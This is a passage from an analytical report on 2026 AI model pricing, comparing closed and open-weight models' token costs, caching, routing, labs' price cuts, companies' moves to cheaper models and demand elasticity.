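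Token use can differ just as much between closed models. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost less than half as much per coding task as Fable 5, for the same score. Prices for input, output and reused input were the same for both models, so Astra must have needed far fewer tokens.

OpenAI claims an even larger difference for its newest model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost, although the two models have the same headline prices. OpenAI made this comparison itself, on one test, so buyers shouldn't expect such a large saving in general.

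Agents make caching important too. At each step of a task, an agent's model has to take in the whole conversation so far, most of which it has already processed. The seller keeps the results of that processing in a cache and charges much less to reuse them. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million cached tokens for Fable 5.2, compared with $8 for new input.

OpenAI's billing formula multiplies new input, cached input and output tokens by their separate rates and adds up the results. Suppose an agent fixes a software bug over a few dozen steps. It reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads 2 million from the cache, and writes 50,000 with Fable 5.2 or 100,000 with GLM-5.3. Suppose also that GLM's cached tokens cost a tenth as much as its new ones, and that Fable succeeds 90% of the time and GLM 60%. An engineer who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt.

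| | Fable 5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.80 | $0.14 |
| Cached input | $0.40 | $0.28 |
| Output | $2.00 | $0.44 |
| **One attempt** | **$3.20** | **$0.86** |
| Tokens per successful fix, including retries | $3.56 | $1.43 |
| Tokens and checking per successful fix | $9.11 | $9.77 |

Fable's output price is nine times GLM's, but one attempt costs less than four times as much, and a successful fix about two and a half times as much. Once the engineer's time counts, Fable is slightly cheaper. (Without caching, one attempt with Fable would have cost $18.80.)

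The result depends heavily on how long the engineer spends checking the work. GLM is cheaper if checking takes less than about four minutes, and much cheaper if software can do it automatically. The example also assumes that the engineer catches every failure. An error that reached customers could easily cost more than all the tokens in the table.

Speed matters when someone is waiting for a model's output. Kimi K3 would take about 51 minutes to write 100,000 tokens at the speeds Taboga reports, Fable 5 about 23 minutes and GLM-5.2 about 9. Anthropic charges twice the normal price for a version of Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times as fast, so some customers will evidently pay more for speed.

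### Why open-weight tokens are cheap

Competition among the companies that host an open-weight model pushes its price towards the cost of renting chips. If a host rents a chip for $3 an hour and the chip generates 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, the host produces 7.2 million tokens an hour at a cost of about 42 cents per million. A host that charged $2 per million would probably soon lose customers to one that charged $1. If the chip sat idle half the time, the cost would double to about 83 cents, so hosts with steady demand have an advantage.

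There is some evidence that some hosts charge less than a model's developer. In June, *The Unbearable Cheapness of Open Weight Models*, by the software developer O'Claire (2026), showed a listing for DeepSeek at 9 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek's launch price for V4 Flash was 14 cents, so if the listing was for the same model, another host was selling it for about a third less.

This competition takes time to develop, especially for very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot announced it before publishing the weights. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. It had little reason to charge less, since customers had few other places to run the model.

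Hosts also don't have to recover the cost of training, which is probably the most important reason for the gap. As the previous section showed, Anthropic's cost of revenue was only about 15% of its sales in the first half of 2026. If that average applied to Fable 5, serving it cost Anthropic about $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Zhipu charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2. On this rough estimate, most of the gap between the two models' prices was the margin that pays for Anthropic's research and other costs. Fable may well cost more to serve than Anthropic's average model, which would make the margin smaller.

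A lab can charge that margin because it controls who sells its model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control but still has to pay for its research, so cheap hosting today doesn't guarantee a steady supply of good new models.

Many open-weight models are also designed to use little compute per token. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs far less arithmetic than a model of the same size that uses them all. But closed labs generally don't publish the sizes of their models and may well use the same technique, so it's not clear that open-weight models need less compute than closed models of the same quality.

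Some developers may be selling tokens at a loss, a possibility O'Claire raises without evidence either way. Franzen's price list shows that temporary discounts are common. LongCat-2.0, another cheap Chinese model, cost 60% less than its standard price in September, and Google was also offering half-price introductory rates on its closed models until December. But a discount doesn't prove that the seller is losing money.

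Other companies can afford to give models away because they earn their money elsewhere. In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from doing so.

Chinese developers may benefit from state support too, such as cheap electricity or computing power. It is hard to tell how much this lowers prices for customers. If independent hosts outside China can sell the same models at similar prices without losing money, Chinese subsidies can't explain the low cost of serving them, though they could still have helped pay for training.

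Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, could save developers a lot of money. American labs have accused Chinese developers of doing this with closed models. At list prices, a billion output tokens from Fable 5 would have cost $50,000, while the Stanford AI Index, cited by Taboga, estimates that the compute to train GPT-4 cost about $79 million. But a developer still has to train its own model on the outputs, and nobody outside these companies knows how much the outputs contribute to that model's quality. Taboga regards the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved.

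Anthropic treats distillation as a threat and screens for it. Fable 5 automatically passes suspected distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Finout, which sells software for managing cloud costs. But even if distillation works well, it mainly reduces the cost of developing a model. It may help explain how a developer can afford to publish a good model, but a host pays the same to rent chips regardless of how the developer trained the model.

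DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million to train R1's base model and about $294,000 on a later stage. The first figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have questioned DeepSeek's claims. R1's low price is undisputed, at 55 cents per million input tokens compared with $15 for a comparable OpenAI model.

### What the premium pays for

A lab with too few chips has little reason to compete on price. If it halved its price and demand tripled, it would have to turn customers away or rent more compute at short notice, which Anthropic found expensive in the third quarter.

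OpenAI's prices show how much customers will pay to be served first. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a million output tokens cost $20 if the customer can wait, $40 normally, $80 in fast mode and $120 in ultrafast mode. The ultrafast price will rise to $240 in March 2027. Faster service costs more to provide because each chip serves fewer customers at once, but the discounts for waiting also encourage customers to move less urgent work away from busy hours, when compute is scarcest.

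A shortage of compute raises the price of open-weight models too, because their hosts also need chips. DeepSeek's peak price is an example. The shortage can therefore keep the labs' prices high without widening the gap between the labs and their cheaper rivals.

The labs need the premium to help fund their research, but customers will pay it mainly when mistakes cost them more than tokens do. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) advises businesses to match the model to the stakes, urgency and cost of error at each step. For example, an expensive model might plan a change to a program, and a cheap one might then write the code and run the tests. The advice is sensible, but customers who follow it will buy fewer expensive tokens.

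OpenAI seems to charge more where its models are worth more. GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that only approved customers can use, costs twice as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. Some of the difference may pay for vetting customers, but a security team has little reason to mind the higher price if the model helps it find a serious flaw before an attacker does.

Taboga argues that customers also pay for things that don't come with downloaded weights, such as reliable service, contracts they can trust and tools their staff already know. These give a lab some protection even when a rival's model is equally good. They are probably worth more to a bank than to a programmer working alone.

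### The price cuts of 2026

Prices were high before the cuts. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April at twice the price of GPT-5.4, according to the news site gentic.news, and kept that price for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) covers most of the cuts that followed.

| Date | What changed | New price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
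| June 30 | Anthropic launches Sonnet 5 at a temporary low price | $2 / $10 |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-range model, by 20% | $2 / $12 |
| August 10 | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's price permanent | $2 / $10 |
| August 21 | OpenAI temporarily cuts GPT-5.6 Sol, from $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| September 1 | Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 with cached input 75% cheaper | $10 / $50 |
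| September 22 | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 |
| September 22 | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| September 22 | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5, down from $5 / $25 for Opus 5 | $4 / $20 |
| September 29 | OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with cached input 50% cheaper | $2 / $10 |
| November 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |
| November 17 | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

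Anthropic introduced Sonnet 5 at a lower price than Sonnet 4.6, which had cost about $3 and $15, and planned to raise the price after an introductory period. Eleven days after OpenAI cut the price of Luna, Anthropic announced that Sonnet 5's lower price would stay. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna were also permanent.

The price cuts to cached input matter a great deal for agents. Woolf estimates that Fable 5.1's cheaper cache alone made it 70–75% cheaper to use, because cached tokens account for 96–99% of the total in coding work. That estimate is probably too high, because each cached token costs much less than a new one, so even if 98% of tokens are cached, they make up a smaller share of the bill. In the bug-fixing example, the cheaper cache would cut the bill by 27% with the 2 million cached tokens assumed above, or by about half if the agent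 reread enough text to bring the cached share to 98%.

The same bug-fixing task, with 50,000 output tokens for every model, shows how unevenly prices fell:

| | June | November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-6 Luna | $0.60 | $0.055 | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6.2 Sol | $3.00 | $0.90 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5, then Fable 5.2 | $5.50 | $3.20 | 42% |

If the newer models also need fewer tokens, as OpenAI says its own do, the real price falls were larger. Customers are also spending less per token. Woolf cites data from Vercel, whose gateway connects software to many models, showing that the average cost per token had fallen to 43% of its April level by October. That average reflects both lower prices and any shift towards cheaper models.

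### Why did the labs cut?

OpenAI's explanation is that its models became cheaper to serve. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the low-level software that runs on its chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%, and had run experiments that made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. If these gains were separate, they would reduce costs by about 30%, far less than 80%.

OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, and Luna may have benefited from them more than Sol did. But if Luna's serving cost fell by 30%, and OpenAI wasn't selling it at a loss after the price cut, then serving it before the cut cost at most about 29% of the old price, which means a margin of at least about 71%. High margins allowed OpenAI to cut prices so deeply, though they didn't cause the cuts.

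Competition explains the size and timing of the cuts better. At its June price, Luna would have cost about 18 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Flash on the bug-fixing task. Woolf points out that without the 80% cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on both labs and that customers had come to care much more about price.

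The uneven price cuts support this explanation. Better software should reduce the cost of serving both large and small models, though not necessarily by the same amount. Prices fell most for small models, which have many cheap open-weight rivals, and least for the most capable models, which have few. The comparison is imperfect because the labs also replaced the models, and the new ones may be smaller.

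OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other. They launched cheaper models on the same day in September, and in November they cut the prices of their best models to the same level within about a week of each other. Efficiency also played a part. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needed less compute than Opus 5 and that its price reflected this. But a lab with no serious rivals could have kept the savings as profit.

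A lab might also cut prices to make customers more dependent on it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer whose customer builds a product on its model and may later switch to a new rival. If the customer learns a lot that is useful only with that model, the developer does best to charge little at first, so that the customer uses the model heavily and becomes reluctant to leave. If the customer gains little such knowledge, the developer does better to charge a high price while it can.

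This probably isn't the main reason for the 2026 cuts. Woolf says programmers can often try a different model by changing one setting, so a low price now would do little to keep them later. Rivals had also already arrived, which made it much harder for the labs to charge high prices. Xu and colleagues' argument is more convincing for a large company that has spent months adapting its systems to one model.

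Google has since gone the other way, doubling the prices of its best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, on December 1 (Faisal 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). A call that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000 now costs 18 cents instead of 9. Google had announced the increase in advance, so it doesn't show that competition has weakened. Even at the new price, Google charges half as much per token as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their best models, which will make it hard for either lab to raise prices again soon.

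## Which work customers move to cheaper models

Many customers began moving work to cheaper models before the labs' big price cuts. They have mostly moved simple, high-volume work, such as summarising calls and sorting email, and kept closed models for difficult coding and planning. The shift is already very large in tokens on some marketplaces, but much smaller in dollars.

### From spending caps to replacement

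Until early 2026, many companies encouraged their staff to use as much AI as they could. One rated developers on how well they used it, according to *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers. Some companies then faced large bills. *The Pulse* reported that Uber had spent its AI budget for the year in three months, and a consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

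Companies first capped what employees could spend on AI, according to The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal. Caps are quick to introduce but stop useful work as well as waste, so companies then looked for ways to do the same work for less. The simplest was to change a tool's default model, which cut costs by 30% at one software company of about 2,000 people. Routing, or sending each request to the cheapest model judged good enough for it, takes more effort. Some companies went further and replaced closed models for whole classes of work.

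These stages overlapped. By May, Gergely had already found companies testing routers and open-weight models while they set monthly limits for each developer.

Companies seem to save more by moving work to cheaper models than by controlling spending. Databricks, which sells tools for running AI models, interviewed engineers at Stripe, Coinbase, Uber and Ramp, and reported that open-weight models saved the most, followed by routing, while spending controls saved much less. Databricks has a commercial interest in that finding, but Uber's own figures are consistent with it. Uber cut the cost of an AI session by 52%, and its total AI spending has been flat since March although it uses far more tokens. It gives small subtasks to cheap models and runs expensive models at medium effort. For code review, the most expensive open-weight model costs Uber $0.30 per review, compared with $0.50 to $2.50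 for frontier models.

### How routing works

A router is software that chooses which model handles each request from a company's applications. Mark Austin, a vice president in AT&T's data office, described the company's router in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*. AT&T scores its routing choices on thousands of benchmark tasks. The router also factors in each model's price on different clouds, and sends a request to a premium model when an open one probably can't handle it.

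Another approach is to try the cheap model first. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, gave an open-weight model a way to call Fable 5 when a task looks hard. This works only if the cheap model can identify tasks it can't handle.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents with a cheap model and $1 with an expensive one. A company tries the cheap model first, tests every result automatically, and uses the expensive model when the cheap one fails. If the cheap model succeeds 80% of the time, the average task costs 30 cents, because one task in five needs both models. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, the average is $1.05, which is more than using the expensive model alone. The break-even success rate is 10%, the ratio of the two prices. Trying the cheap model first therefore saves money on a wide range of tasks, provided the tests catch its failures.

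Software can check whether a program runs, but it can't as easily check whether a summary left out the customer's main complaint. Suppose a cheaper model saved 70 cents per task, but one task in 20 ended with an unnoticed mistake that the expensive model would have avoided. The company would lose money if the average mistake cost more than $14. A company therefore needs tests based on its own work before it can safely decide which tasks to send to a cheaper model, and it has to keep those tests current. Uber reruns its benchmarks every week.

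Switching models partway through a task can also cost more than it saves, because the new model can't use the old one's cache. For example, an agent might have 300,000 tokens of conversation in Fable 5.2's cache, and read 5,000 new tokens and write 1,000 at each step. The table uses the same prices as the bug-fixing example in the previous section.

| | Stay on Fable 5.2 | Switch to GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
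| Next step | $0.14 | $0.43 |
| Each later step | $0.14 | $0.05 |

The switch saves money only if the agent has at least five steps left. If the router then sends the agent back to Fable after the cache has expired, rereading the conversation costs at least $2.40, the cost of 17 ordinary steps. Austin says that AT&T's router accounts for this and that most off-the-shelf routers don't.

Routing is still less common than the publicity suggests. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses licensed records from OpenRouter, a model marketplace. In the latest month of the data, only 36% of applications used more than one model.

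### What companies have moved

The companies that have described their choices mostly divide the work in a similar way.

| Company | Moved to cheaper models | Kept on closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Call transcription, customer service, summaries of code | Complex coding |
| Telnyx (infrastructure for AI agents) | Carrying out the agents' plans | Planning and final review |
| Harvey | Legal tasks, using models it trained further | Tasks that look hard |
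| Tinder | Some requests from ordinary users | The rest |
| Lindy (AI assistants) | Everything | Nothing |

AT&T is the best-documented large case. Tan's *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (New York Times, 2026) reports that open models handled 20% of the company's AI use in May and 40% by September. Accounts of its target differ. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times, gives 70% within a year, while PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* gives 60–70% of employees' queries "in the coming years."

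AT&T looks first at its oldest uses of AI when deciding what to move to cheaper models. Austin thinks open models are six to ten months behind the frontier, so an open model should now be able to do anything a closed model was doing more than a year ago. AT&T applied this rule to its 150 or so AI applications and found that about a quarter of its tokens could move to open models. Seven of the applications didn't need a generative model.

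AT&T's chief data officer, Andy Markus, told Tan that the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs, while Austin told Fierce Network that costs had stayed relatively flat. These statements can both be true because AT&T's use has grown from about 8 billion tokens a day last year to 45 billion, so a flat bill means that the cost per token fell by about 82%. In a passage Gergely quotes, The Information reports that AT&T saved up to 56% on some advanced tasks, with a 2% loss in quality, but Gergely describes this as a 56% cut in the company's AI bill.

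If the 40% refers to tokens, AT&T still sends about 27 billion tokens a day to closed models, more than three times its total use last year. But its bill is flat, and part of that bill now pays for running open models. So AT&T is probably giving the labs far more work than a year ago for no more money.

Tinder's AI bill rose sharply before the company moved any work to cheaper models. In January, its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year. By July, the projected yearly bill was $10 million, and he said he didn't want another tenfold increase. He thinks today's frontier models are already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, so he will have less reason to pay extra for frontier models as open models catch up. Tinder hasn't said how much it has saved, but even half the projected bill would be five times what it planned to spend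 in January.

Lindy, a start-up whose assistants manage email and calendars, replaced all its closed models. Its founder, Flo Crivello, found that DeepSeek's V4 matched Anthropic's Sonnet on this work at about a tenth of the cost, according to 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic急了？* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The switch saved millions of dollars.

Harvey's results depend on extra training. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* reports a test on 100 legal tasks in which a version of Kimi that Harvey had trained further passed 15% and cost $84 to run, while Anthropic's Opus passed 14% and cost $954, about eleven times as much. The one-task difference could easily be luck, so the test gives no good reason to think Kimi is better at legal work. Both models failed about six tasks in seven, so a lawyer would still have to check everything, which would probably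 cost far more than running either model.

Pinterest has also trained open models on its own data. Its chief executive told investors that these models cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed models and worked better for Pinterest's purposes.

Cursor, which makes coding tools, calculated that building a web browser from scratch would cost just over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 with a mix of its own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Cursor benefits when customers mix models, because it sells Composer, which it built on Kimi, and its software works with many companies' models. The comparison is also dated. Between June and November, the bug-fixing task in the previous section became 70% cheaper on OpenAI's Sol, which started at GPT-5.5's price. A similar cut would lower the cost of building the browser with OpenAI's model alone to about $3,000.

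Other people who promote cheaper models also have commercial interests. Tunguz is an investor. Jerry Tang runs a company that sells access to many models, and he told Tan that some Chinese models are 80–90% as powerful as the labs' for as little as 20% of the price. The buyers are more believable, though a customer who talks publicly about leaving may also be hoping for a discount.

The effect on the labs depends on whether the customer's bill falls or just stops rising. Coinbase's chief executive says the exchange halved its AI spending by steering staff towards Kimi and GLM. Uber and AT&T used their savings to run more AI on roughly the same budget.

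### Usage on OpenRouter

Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI went from processing 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in a week of January 2026 to 23% in a week of July, according to Taboga. Their weekly volume rose from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, but that of all other models combined grew almost sixteenfold, from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion.

The labs lost most of their share of tokens on OpenRouter, but the number of tokens they sold there nearly tripled. Their average price per token would have had to fall by about 65% for them to earn less in July than in January, which is unlikely because most of the price cuts came later.

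American customers made the same shift. Tan reports that open models' share of American use on OpenRouter rose from 10% to 58% in the year to August. Fortune (2026) also gives 58%, but for Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens in mid-July. On Vercel's gateway, the open-weight share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August. DeepSeek's share there rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, so fast that a few large customers may account for much of the increase.

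OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Borri and colleagues estimate that it handled about 2% of the world's tokens in the spring, though it has grown quickly since. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) explain in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that its traffic excludes large companies that negotiate their own contracts and people who use the labs' own products, such as ChatGPT. It also excludes companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. OpenRouter's typical customer is a software developer who wants to be able to switch models and can do so by changing one line of text.

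OpenRouter matters even less to the labs' revenue. Anthropic earned about $2.7 million there in one week of September 2025, or about 2.5% of its total revenue of about $106 million a week.

OpenRouter is more useful for showing what customers do when switching is easy. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue there halves within about twelve weeks, and that newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the share it loses. The decline is fastest in programming, where the labs sell many of their most expensive tokens. A model's share of tokens halves in nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and doesn't decline in translation.

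Customers are no more likely to keep using open-weight models than closed ones. Borri and colleagues found that 4.8% of the accounts that tried an open-weight model were still using it in the twelfth week, compared with 5.4% for closed models.

### Tokens and dollars

Borri and colleagues had data on what customers actually paid on OpenRouter and how many tokens they used. The table's 2025 figures come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which estimates revenue from list prices.

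| OpenRouter | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| First week of 2024 | 84% | 48% |
| May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Mid-April 2026 | 48% | 15% |

The 2024 figures come from a marketplace with less than a thousandth of its April 2026 traffic, so the other two rows are more informative. In April, closed models earned 85% of the revenue with 52% of the tokens, which means the average closed token brought in 5.2 times as much revenue as the average open-weight one. Anthropic alone took about 42% of the revenue in late May with 11% of the tokens, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026).

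This is only limited reassurance for the labs, because open-weight models' share of the money nearly quadrupled in less than a year, and April was before most of the shift that Taboga describes. If closed models still earned 5.2 times as much per token as open-weight models in July, the four labs' 23% of tokens would have brought in about 61% of the money, well below 85%. This estimate is rough because it treats every other model as open-weight.

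*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, describes closed models as capturing high-value tasks and open models as capturing high-volume, lower-value ones. This fits what companies say about their own choices. But a high price doesn't prove that a task is valuable, since some customers may be paying it only because they haven't got round to switching.

### Businesses at large

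Many ordinary businesses seem to have tried open-weight models, but few depend on them. The research firm IDC surveyed 260 decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 47% said they used a Chinese model for at least one purpose, and about one in five reported extensive use.

Other observers see much less switching. In August, PwC's chief AI engineer, Scott Likens, said that open-weight models were one of his clients' top three topics but he didn't see anyone using them at scale (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told Kulp that business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, too slowly to threaten the frontier labs much.

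These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company that uses Qwen to sort support tickets counts towards IDC's 47% even if it spends a thousand times as much on Claude. Spending data understate the switch, because a company that replaces a $100,000 closed model with an $8,000 open one moves all of the work but adds only $8,000 to open-weight spending. If the company runs the open model on rented chips, Ramp's data may show only a payment to a cloud company.

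In Ramp's data, the 1% of businesses that spend the most on AI cut that spending by 10% in August. Gergely would bet that these companies paid less per token rather than using fewer tokens. August was the first full month after OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%, so part of the fall may come from the labs' own price cuts. One month is too short to show a trend, and Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the quarter that included August.

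### The savings customers passed up in 2025

Few customers switched to cheaper open models in 2025, even though these models cost far less than closed ones and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science questions. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September that year and found that closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue.

It is hard to tell how much less open models cost, because the published figures are inconsistent. MIT Sloan, in its summary of the study, says that open models are 87% cheaper and also that companies pay six times as much for closed ones. But if open models were 87% cheaper, closed models would cost nearly eight times as much. Taboga likewise puts "around six times" next to prices of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, which differ by a factor of eight.

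Nagle and Yue report that open models cost on average 15.66% as much as closed ones, or about a sixth, but the average summer prices they give, $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, differ by a factor of about eight. Open models had 20.67% of the tokens and 4.18% of the revenue in the study, so closed models earned about six times as much per token. Six is therefore the better figure for what customers paid, and it is close to the 5.2 that Borri and colleagues' data imply for April 2026.

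To estimate the possible savings, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that had an open rival with both a better test score and a lower price. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue calculated that if everyone using such a closed model had switched, spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70.6%. The same percentage cut to the estimated $35.1 billion market for model use in 2025 would save $24.8 billion a year. Other assumptions give savings of $20 billion to $48 billion.

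The estimate probably overstates what customers could have saved. Test scores are weak evidence that a model fits a particular job, and a cheap model that writes twice as many tokens loses part of its price advantage. The calculation also leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have had good reasons to stay, and that some could have saved money by choosing a cheaper closed model instead. They also extrapolated from less than 1% of the market, although they argue that OpenRouter's customers are more willing than most to try open models.

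The same $25 billion was revenue for the labs, and it depended on something other than price and test scores. By 2026 that revenue had become less secure, at least on OpenRouter. Some of the customers who stayed in 2025 were probably just slow to switch.

### What keeps customers

Switching models in an established product takes much more work than changing one line of text, as OpenRouter's customers do. Crivello told Digital Today that moving Lindy to DeepSeek took "100 times more work than expected". Lindy had spent six to nine months evaluating open models, and its engineers had to test them on real work and rewrite their prompts. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies that have already tested and approved a model to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers. A company that runs the model itself also has to choose hardware and decide who is responsible for it.

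Customers also get used to the tools around a model. A programmer who uses Anthropic's Claude Code has already given it permissions and connected it to the company's systems, and often pays by subscription. Losing a subscription deal can lead a customer to switch models. Telnyx ran 1,000 agents on an Anthropic subscription that cost $200 per employee, until Anthropic stopped letting customers use its subscriptions with outside software. Paying by use would have cost about $100,000 a day, so Telnyx rebuilt its system around Zhipu's models. It still pays for Fable to plan the work and OpenAI's Sol to review it.

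Contracts matter most to banks, hospitals and governments. Taboga notes that these customers need to know where their data goes and want a supplier they can hold liable if something goes wrong. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model could offer some of that assurance. Data concerns can also favour open models. Digital Realty, a data-centre company, runs its internal chat system on open-weight models on private machines so that customer data never reaches an outside lab.

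Chinese models raise further worries because Chinese law can require the country's companies to cooperate with its intelligence services, and Congress is investigating Airbnb and Cursor over their use of Chinese models. An American company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers doesn't send anything to China, but it still has to consider whether the model is unsafe or biased. In July, the main AI services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google still didn't offer the newest Chinese open-weight models, so many large customers couldn't easily use them.

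NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) found that many companies using Chinese models are wary of publicity, so public examples probably understate how much these models are used. AT&T avoids Chinese models and relies on American open models from Google, Nvidia and Meta. It still reached 40%, so a ban on Chinese models would slow the move to open models but not stop it.

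The labs' best protection against cheaper models is probably their quality on hard tasks. Researchers cited by 智东西 estimate that the best closed models are four to six months ahead of open ones on complex work. Once open models can do a task well enough, customers have little reason to pay more for a closed model, which is why AT&T can move work that is a year old. The labs therefore need a steady supply of new tasks that only their latest models can do.

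Sellers are also giving tokens away. Marty Kausas, chief executive of the customer-support company Pylon, estimates the company has received about $1.6 million of free tokens from one vendor this year, plus smaller amounts from two others. He sees "zero loyalty" among buyers. Free tokens may keep a customer's usage with a vendor, but they bring in no money to pay for compute until the customer starts paying.

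Customers who leave can also come back. Crivello said Lindy might return if Anthropic cut its prices dramatically. Since then, the price of Sonnet's output tokens has fallen by a third, while the price of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output tokens, which was 87 cents per million in July, has more than doubled. Sonnet's now cost two and a half to five times as much as DeepSeek's, down from about 17 times. Lindy would still pay more at Anthropic, and it would have to test its product and rewrite its prompts again.

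## Whether cheaper models shrink or enlarge total demand

Anthropic lost a customer when Lindy moved to DeepSeek. But low prices also lead companies to use AI for work they couldn't afford before, and some of that new work may go to the labs. Most estimates suggest that when prices fall, use grows too little in the short run to make up for the lower price, so customers spend less. Demand for chips should fall less than this spending, because sellers of cheap tokens have thin margins and spend most of their revenue on computing.

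### What a price cut does to revenue

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. It is negative because people buy less when the price rises, but economists usually leave out the minus sign. They call demand elastic if the figure is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

Suppose the elasticity is the same at every price, and call it e. The quantity sold then varies as the price to the power −e:

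quantity = A × price^(−e)

A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the models are and how many companies know how to use them. Revenue is price times quantity, so

revenue = A × price^(1−e)

An 80% price cut leaves the price at 0.2 times its old level, which multiplies revenue by 0.2^(1−e).

| Elasticity | Tokens sold after an 80% price cut | Revenue after the cut |
|---|---|---|
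| 0.06 | 1.1 times as many | 22% of the old level |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as many | 45% |
| 1 | 5 times as many | 100% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as many | 224% |

A company with a fixed AI budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it spends the same amount at any price. Uber and AT&T have behaved roughly like this, as their bills stayed flat while their use rose sharply. Coinbase halved its spending, which is more like an elasticity below 1.

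OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30 but hasn't published the model's sales. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that enterprise revenue grew 32% from June to July, as reported by Roytburg (2026) in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. The price cut can hardly explain that growth, because it came at the end of July.

If elasticity is 1, a price cut leaves revenue unchanged but can still reduce profit. Suppose a lab charges $1 for tokens that cost 15 cents to serve, in line with Anthropic's 85% gross margin. If it cuts the price to 20 cents, its gross profit falls from 85 cents to 5. It would have to sell 17 times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit, which requires an elasticity of about 1.8. If the cost of serving each token also fell by 80%, an elasticity of 1 would be enough.

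### Estimates from OpenRouter

The lowest estimate comes from *State of AI*, which plots each model's use on OpenRouter against the average price customers paid per token. On the trend line, a model that cost 10% less had only 0.5–0.7% more use, which implies an elasticity of about 0.06. If that figure applied to a lab's price cuts, an 80% cut would reduce the lab's revenue by 78%.

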